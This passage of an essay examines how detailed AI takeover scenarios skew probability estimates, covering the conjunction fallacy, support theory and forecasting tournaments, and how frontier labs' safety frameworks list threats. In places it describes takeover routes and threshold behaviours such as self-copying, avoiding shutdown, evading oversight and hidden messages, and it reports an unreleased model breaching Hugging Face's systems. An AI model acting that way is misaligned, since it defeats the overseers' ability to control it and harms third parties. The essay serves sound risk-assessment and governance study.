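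The average estimate was 0.14 percent for a suspension and 0.47 percent for an invasion with a suspension. These are geometric means, which a few very high answers can't dominate. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because any future that contains both an invasion and a suspension contains a suspension. Judging a combination to be more probable than one of its parts is the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters made the same error about oil, giving 0.22 percent to a 30 percent drop in American consumption and 0.36 percent to the same drop with a dramatic rise in prices.

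Yudkowsky points out in his earlier post *Conjunction Fallacy* that the result can't come from people reading "a suspension" as "a suspension without an invasion", because the first group never saw the invasion mentioned. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version that didn't use the word "probability". Students chose a sequence of colors and won $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65 percent preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses. But it has a larger share of green, which makes it look more like what such a die would produce.

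Detail is especially persuasive when it supplies a cause. When students compared "Mr. F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr. F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58 percent wrongly called the second more probable. When the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G., only 29 percent made the error. Motives have a similar effect. Students thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police than that the suspect had killed an employee at all.

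Takeover stories are full of causes and motives. In the Sable story, the AI releases a virus because it knows that people will turn to it for a cure. A reader may find this more believable than the prediction alone that an AI will cause a pandemic, although that prediction also covers every other reason an AI might have for causing one.

Long plots also make it hard to judge an attacker's chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of succeeding if the earlier ones did. Each step sounds plausible, but the whole story has only about a 35 percent chance of coming true. If the attacker had a backup for each step, just as reliable and independent of the original, the chance of success would be about 90 percent. A story usually shows only one version of each step, so readers can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

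Detailed scenarios can also distort judgments about plans for controlling an AI. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios lead people to overestimate a plan's chance of success when success takes a series of likely steps and failure can happen in many unlikely ways. A company's detailed account of how its safeguards will work therefore deserves as much suspicion as a detailed story about how an AI will get past them.

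Tversky and Kahneman said that a scenario can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or set a bound on its probability. A lower-bound argument uses a story in these ways. The mistake is to treat how easily we can picture the story as a measure of how likely it is. Yudkowsky mocks this mistake in his post by asking readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to each prediction. The same question now applies to the book's Sable story, and the book's answer is that it predicts only the ending.

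### What people overlook when nobody lists it

Someone who has never heard a takeover story can still be biased. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A description's support, s, is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). Splitting A into named parts usually increases its total support, even though the event is the same.

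In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in her lower right abdomen. Half of them, chosen at random, divided 100 percent between stomach flu, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which got 50 percent on average. The other half saw a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together got 69 percent, though they cover the same cases as "none of the above" on the short list. Stomach flu got 31 percent on the short list and 16 percent on the longer one.

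These doctors all knew about appendicitis, the textbook cause of such pain, but they still gave it too little weight or forgot it when nobody had written it down.

People make the same error when judging machines. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which people saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the diagram listed six types of fault, they put 7.8 percent of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed three of the six, that figure should have risen to 46.8 percent, but it only doubled. Mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience adjusted almost as little for the missing faults.

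A person who says "I can't think of a way an AI could win" is in a similar position to someone looking at the shortened diagram. They probably give too little weight to whatever is missing, and their experience may not prevent this. But experts already knew about all the items missing from the diagrams in these experiments. The results therefore support giving more weight to known attack routes that a person hasn't listed, and have little bearing on routes nobody has discovered.

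Naming a possibility does not always make an estimate more accurate. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14 percent for dying in the hospital, 26 percent for dying later but within a year, 55 percent for living between one and ten years, and 69 percent for living longer. These add up to 164 percent instead of 100, and all four exceeded the rates in published studies. Each group gave too much weight to the one outcome described to it.

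Slovic and colleagues say that merely discussing an unlikely hazard in public may also make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. In their example, scientists in the 1970s raised the remote possibility that genetically engineered organisms could escape from laboratories. The most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

### Which estimate to correct

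The two biases can require opposite corrections to the same pair of estimates. Suppose a listener gives takeover by any means a 3 percent chance, then hears the Sable story and gives that story 5 percent. At least one estimate has to change, because the story is only one way a takeover could happen. The listener should lower the 5 if the plot made the story seem more likely than it is, and raise the 3 if the plot revealed a route they had overlooked.

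Even the Istanbul result can be read both ways. Poland was under martial law in 1982, and a forecaster who saw only the question about diplomatic relations may not have thought of an invasion, so the estimate of 0.14 percent could have been too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but one year is almost no evidence of whether an estimate below half a percent was right.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. Support theory's formula shows why this helps. Suppose a listener assigns a support of 1 to takeover and 9 to no takeover, which gives takeover a probability of 10 percent. If an advocate then names three routes to takeover, each with a support of 0.8, the total support for takeover rises to 2.4 and its probability to 2.4/11.4, or 21 percent. If a skeptic then names ways of detecting or stopping the AI that raise the support for no takeover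 to 20, the probability of takeover falls back to 11 percent.

Knowing about the error may also help. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students the argument for betting on the shorter color sequence beside the tempting argument for the longer one, 76 percent recognized the first as correct. A similar argument about a person's character was much less convincing, and judging character is closer to what a takeover story requires.

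### When skeptics and worried experts argued at length

If bad framing were the main reason people disagree about AI takeover, long discussion between informed people should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried such discussions twice.

Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, explains that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to produce agreement, but mostly didn't. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster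 gave 0.38 percent.

The Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. That gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk, and accuracy on questions about the next three years might not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

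In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with a smaller group and a single subject. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls among 22 people. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. The project found them through the wider effective altruism community and staff of its funder, Open Philanthropy. The table gives each group's median answers.

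| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

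An existential catastrophe here means extinction, or a collapse that keeps the human population tiny or extremely poor for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous wouldn't count, so the skeptics' 0.12 percent is not an estimate of the chance of takeover. The last row is closer to one, but it also covers a change that people welcomed.

Persuasion explained little of the small shifts in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap either, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

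People in other fields who work with their opponents also seldom change their minds completely. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars who answered said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated. The AI project also deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly. Its failure to produce agreement is therefore weak evidence that disagreements about AI are unusually hard to resolve.

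Rosenberg and colleagues list four key disagreements, one of which is whether killing all humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI. Some skeptics argued that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The other three disagreements were about when AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how well society would respond. Describing a convincing attack would therefore have addressed only part of the skeptics' doubt.

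The groups also differed over what kind of argument to trust. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments and to the precedent of humans driving less intelligent species extinct. The skeptics doubted that long chains of reasoning helped much with forecasting, and tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Research on the conjunction fallacy supports their caution about long chains. But a history of slow change can also mislead people about what to expect. Slovic and colleagues report that people living on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they have recently seen as the worst they need to worry about.

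The skeptics said they would respond to demonstrations. Their views would change most with the answers to questions about the development of lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned participants looked more to progress in alignment research. Both groups cared whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the skeptics more worried, and years of progress without one would reassure the concerned participants.

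Even so, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair of opponents. Their example of an informative question involves a skeptic who starts at 1 percent and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the answer will be alarming. An alarming answer would more than triple the skeptic's estimate, to 3.37 percent, but leave it far below 20 percent. A reassuring answer would lower it to 0.41 percent. (The average is still 1 percent, since 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1.)

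The attacks by Mythos 5 in 2026 are closer to what the skeptics wanted to see than anything available in 2023, but they don't show that an AI could keep itself running while governments tried to shut it down.

### How reviewers received the Sable story

Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* give some idea of how a detailed story affects informed readers. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recommends the book to people who doubt that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. The reviewer thinks the book is strongest on this point.

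But the reviewer already believed the point from experience as a parent, not because of the story. A five-year-old who has been playing with superglue can't imagine how a parent works out what happened, even though there is glue on the floor and on the child's hands. A child who lies to one parent about what the other said doesn't realize that the parents can text each other. These are good examples of unlisted routes because the child could understand each one after a short explanation. In both examples, the parents are more capable than the child and also own the house.

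The Argument found the book weaker on other issues, such as whether people could build a superintelligence that answers questions but has no long-term goals of its own. The story does little to settle that issue, since it starts with an AI that has such goals. The reviewer was also unconvinced that a company might create superintelligence by accident overnight.

Another reviewer, who had worked on the *AI 2027* scenario and also takes the danger seriously, thought the story hurt the book. Sable becomes dangerous during a short test of a new technique that makes an AI much smarter by running it on more chips at once. The reviewer thought this looked like an extra assumption the authors had added to make their expectations come true. The story then adds hidden messages, stolen cryptocurrency and engineered disease, and each twist gives readers another chance to decide that the whole thing sounds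 crazy. The reviewer preferred the duller plot of *AI 2027*, in which companies gradually hand control of the economy to AI because it is profitable.

This is compatible with the experiments in which added detail made events seem likelier, because Tversky and Kahneman found that the effect depends on whether the details fit together. Few people made the error when the details clashed, as with a man who was bored by music and played jazz for a hobby. Detail probably makes a takeover story more convincing when the audience finds it natural and less convincing when they find it outlandish, which is a practical reason for using only routes that skeptics already accept. Neither reaction is a good guide to how likely the story is, since a dull plot with ten necessary steps can be less likely than a strange one with three.

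Professional reviewers are a poor sample of readers, because most had strong views on AI before they opened the book. In a better test, researchers would randomly assign ordinary readers to the story, an abstract argument of the same length, or neither. They would then ask everyone how likely takeover is by any means, and ask those who read the story how likely its plot is. Anyone who rated the plot as more likely than takeover by any means would be making the same mistake as the forecasters in Istanbul. Some weeks later, the researchers could check whether readers remembered the authors' warning that the plot was only an example.

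More detail about the early stages of a takeover would make no difference to some skeptics. Adler quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who agrees that an AI will probably one day escape from a laboratory, spread across the internet like a virus and do significant damage. But Lee doubts that it could then cause extinction-level harm, partly because he doubts that being so intelligent makes such a difference. To change his mind, a scenario would have to be most convincing about what happens after the escape.

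## What safety rules and tests should cover

A company deciding whether to train or release a model needs safety rules before skeptics and worried experts agree about takeover. Whoever writes those rules has to decide whether to guard only against attacks that somebody has described. Most developers start from a list of dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and names capability thresholds as a common element. A capability threshold is the level of a particular ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections.

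### Which risks count

OpenAI has the strictest requirements for deciding which abilities to track. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it closely tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. It must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must be new, meaning nobody could have caused the harm in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities qualify.

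OpenAI's first criterion makes it company policy that a threat needs a stated mechanism. An AI that could copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources could do much of what Karnofsky's argument for takeover requires. OpenAI puts these abilities in a second tier, the Research Categories, because the threat models are "not yet sufficiently mature". The ability to undermine safeguards is in the same tier. The lack of a detailed threat model therefore lowers a risk's priority, but OpenAI also promises to develop threat models and tests for the abilities in this tier.

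Anthropic made a similar change in 2024. It had treated self-copying as a trigger for stronger safeguards, partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. It then decided that the level of self-copying it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead.

OpenAI does allow for surprises within the categories it tracks. It reserves its highest level, Critical, for abilities that could create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". It has also made some provision for risks outside those categories. The first version of the framework, published as a beta, included a process for identifying unknown risks (OpenAI, 2023). In the current version, OpenAI says it will review its list periodically or when it learns something significant.

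OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how much the criteria for covering a risk matter. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that it did not meet the criteria and that many of the solutions lay with society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objects that the framework applies only to specific things that people can name and measure. The only technical reason Zvi could find for dropping persuasion was the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. But people might be unable to undo persuasion once it had started, because they would have been persuaded not to.

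Google DeepMind, by contrast, lists harmful manipulation among its risks, though it calls the threshold exploratory. OpenAI has since had to return to the subject to meet European and Californian requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. If a model reaches none of the resulting capability levels, DeepMind deems its risk acceptable because it should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. This inference is sound only if the list of paths includes every one that matters.

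DeepMind also says it keeps looking for further kinds of risk, and one of its thresholds doesn't specify a path to harm. A model reaches this threshold when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Not knowing the path is a reason to investigate under this threshold, though it can be a reason to wait under OpenAI's framework.

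Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, sets thresholds for producing known chemical or biological weapons, producing new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It doesn't require a risk to be plausible or measurable. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks", and began requiring a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It must now publish regular Risk Reports that explain how it chose which threats to assess.

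Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 covers "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The August 2026 edition argues, among other things, that "Threat modeling is sufficient", and lists as a limitation that a model's abilities might change suddenly with scale. Arguing that a list of threats is complete is better than assuming it, but Anthropic still chooses the threats and does most of the judging itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes DeepMind for relying on internal judgment.

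The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has the most open list of risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories compile their own list from broad types of risk, such as those to public health, public security and fundamental rights. The list must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code also calls for open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behavior without a particular attack in mind.

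The code also has limits. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to considering the software and computing power that people may combine with a model, but only as far as these are "reasonably foreseeable". A company must repeat the process until every risk it has identified is acceptable, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, but a risk that nobody identified doesn't hold up a release.

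### What a list is good for

Once a company has listed a route, it can build a test for it, decide in advance which results would be alarming, and let someone else check them. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced on August 7, 2026, that the company could not rule out the Critical level of its framework for Astra, an unreleased model. By September 1, it had decided that Astra met that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

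Because OpenAI had described the Critical level in 2025, outsiders could compare what it did with what it had said it would do, and so notice a delay that a general promise to be careful would have hidden. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model got that far. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework on August 18.

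A list also keeps safety work specific. For each way a deployment could cause severe harm, OpenAI's staff have to name a safeguard, a way to test it, and the result that would count as good enough. An auditor can examine each of these, but has no comparable way to examine a promise to guard against everything.

### What a list misses

A model can pass every test on the list and still be able to take over by a route that isn't on it. Cryptographers' security proofs failed in the same way when they left out timing attacks. How much a pass should reassure us depends on the share of dangerous models the tests would catch, as it does with tests for secret hostility.

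Comparing two lists of attack routes made separately gives a rough estimate of how many routes both omit. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and count how many of the next catch have marks. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects their inspections missed. Suppose one team lists 20 attack routes and another lists 15, with 10 routes on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all routes, its 15 are half of the total, so there are 30. The two teams together have listed 25, so about five are missing.

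This estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to think of the obvious routes first. It also excludes undiscovered routes, which neither team could list. And it assumes that the teams work independently, which AI companies don't. OpenAI, for instance, acknowledges that its five criteria draw partly on Meta's framework. The fact that several companies track biological weapons and hacking is therefore weak evidence that nothing else belongs on the list.

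Even with a complete list, tests can also understate the abilities they are meant to measure. OpenAI regards any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users may later find better ways to use the model.

### Nuclear accidents outside the design

Nuclear engineers have worked with such a list for more than half a century. They design a plant to withstand a set of "design-basis accidents" without endangering the public. The classic example is a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, combined with the failure of a safety component. Engineers calculate how hot the fuel would get and how much pressure would build up, and design the pumps and containment building accordingly. Regulators called anything worse "beyond design basis" and for many years required little protection against it, because they considered it very unlikely.

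In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a stuck valve let cooling water escape slowly, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. Engineers had designed the containment building with a different accident in mind, the classic example of a large pipe break, but it still held nearly all the radioactive material.

American regulators then dealt with some of the gaps one at a time. For example, a 1988 rule required plants to cope for a limited period with a total loss of alternating-current (AC) power. The regulators left much of the planning for severe accidents to voluntary industry programs. Japan also relied on voluntary measures. Under its 1990 safety guidelines, designers did not have to consider a long, total loss of AC power, because they could expect someone to repair the lines or the emergency generators.

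On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 meters. Its own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 meters, but the company asked for more study instead of building defenses. The accident therefore partly supports keeping a better list of hazards and acting on it.

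After the 2011 Fukushima accident, regulators required plants to prepare for more than a larger tsunami. In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants to prepare to keep their fuel cool after losing both AC power and normal access to cooling water. The order was not limited to one cause. Plant owners bought portable pumps and generators, stored them where a disaster was unlikely to reach, and set up shared depots in Memphis and Phoenix. That year the International Atomic Energy Agency also began asking designers to consider a set of accidents worse than the design basis. Japan set up a new regulator and made severe-accident measures compulsory in 2013.

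The NRC could set the cause aside because it knew what most meltdowns have in common. After shutdown, a reactor still produces heat, about 6 percent of its full power at first and about half a percent after a day. If nobody removes this heat, the fuel melts. A pump that removes it helps after a flood, a fire or an accident nobody has thought of. Even this isn't a complete defense, since a power surge, not a loss of cooling after shutdown, destroyed the reactor at Chernobyl.

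Nobody has a comparably short and well-tested account of what an AI takeover would require. RAND's four requirements are a candidate, but they came from three scenarios and concern extinction rather than takeover. Unlike an earthquake, an AI could also look for gaps in the defenses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can continue. OpenAI concedes that these safety arguments would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

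### Protection that does not depend on the route

The closest equivalent to the portable pump is a measure that removes something many attacks need. Developers and governments can limit what an AI is able to do, what it can access, or how much of it runs at once. They can also require protections before any test shows a particular danger. All of these measures have downsides even if no attack comes.

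A limit on AI's abilities covers the widest range of risks. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing for risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). By November, he was also proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A speed limit gives people more time to find out what a much more capable AI would do, so one can support it without already knowing.

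Delaying AI also delays its benefits, including the medical advances that drew Amodei to the field. Amodei calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Anthropic similarly argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though it says it would consider pausing in others.

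A speed limit can avoid naming an attack, but it also has to specify how to measure speed, and that measurement can be disputed. Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold is met if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly caused progress to double. If developers' effective use of computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, doubled progress would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic decided not to count a case in which AI kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

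Limits on access disrupt development less than a general slowdown, but the disruption is still noticeable. After one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI restricted what its training systems could reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Many other workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Isolation hampers any attack that needs the internet, including attacks nobody has listed, but it doesn't stop an AI from persuading the people who are allowed to talk to it.

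Access rules also apply to people who might steal a model. DeepMind sets its security levels by how capable a thief they should stop, without specifying a method of theft. It recommends a high level for an AI that could fully automate its research teams, even if this substantially harms innovation. It recommends a lower level for hacking ability because it expects automated defenses to help and thinks the downsides of stricter security would be too great.

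Scale is easier to measure than ability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, whatever the model can do. Regulators can check that figure without imagining an attack, but the threshold will cover some harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. A limit on how many copies of a model can run at once would address Karnofsky's argument more directly. If a developer with enough chips for 10 million copies could run only 100,000, any plan that relied on having many copies would be harder to carry out. The developer would also lose 99 percent of the useful work those copies could have done.

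Margins address a different kind of uncertainty, about how capable a model is or soon will be. DeepMind sets alert levels below its main thresholds so that a model doesn't cross a threshold between assessments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability on some scale doubles every four months and a company tests every six months. Ability can then grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, before the next test. If the tests might also miss half of a model's ability, the company must double that margin and should act when the measured level is about 18 percent of the dangerous one. At that rate of growth, it could be paying for protections ten months before a model needed them.

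### Whether an unlimited threat model can justify anything

If a regulator doesn't have to say how an attack would happen, it seems the regulator could justify any restriction. A company could never show that its model was safe, because someone could always suppose that the model had another way to attack. The same reasoning could support banning spreadsheet software. Defenders of broad rules need a principle that limits which restrictions are justified.

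Under OpenAI's criteria, a danger warrants action when someone can describe and measure it. This protects harmless products, but Zvi worries that it will delay action on some dangers until it is too late. DeepMind's principle is that protections should be proportional to the expected impact of the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". That is sensible, but it gives little guidance when people's estimates of the impact differ by a factor of 100.

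Another proposal is to compare a model with what is already available. DeepMind and OpenAI both allow weaker safeguards in some cases where other companies have released similar models with little protection. But every company can make the same excuse. If ten developers each create an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6 percent, yet each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would reduce that total by only 0.9 percentage points. OpenAI tries to limit this by requiring that its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's and that its change not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when the absolute risk is significant, even if its own share is small.

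Nuclear regulators have an explicit way to decide when to stop adding safeguards, but it still requires judgment. After Fukushima, the NRC's staff recommended filters for emergency vents at reactors of a similar design. The staff's cost-benefit calculation did not justify the filters by itself, so they relied partly on the value of an extra layer of protection against uncertainty. The commissioners eventually decided not to require filters, though Japan and several European countries do. Engineers could at least estimate how often a core might melt. Narayanan and Kapoor class AI takeover as speculative, and nobody can calculate a frequency for it that both sides would accept.

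A better stopping rule for AI would start with a model's general abilities. A spreadsheet can't plan, deceive anyone or act on its own, so no one needs to guard against unknown attacks by it. As models gain these abilities, developers should have to give a stronger argument that a model is safe, including what any takeover would require and why the model lacks it. Whoever imposes a restriction should also say in advance what evidence would lift it. Otherwise, the restriction becomes as hard to test as the fear behind it. In August 2026, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while the company gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, but OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough.
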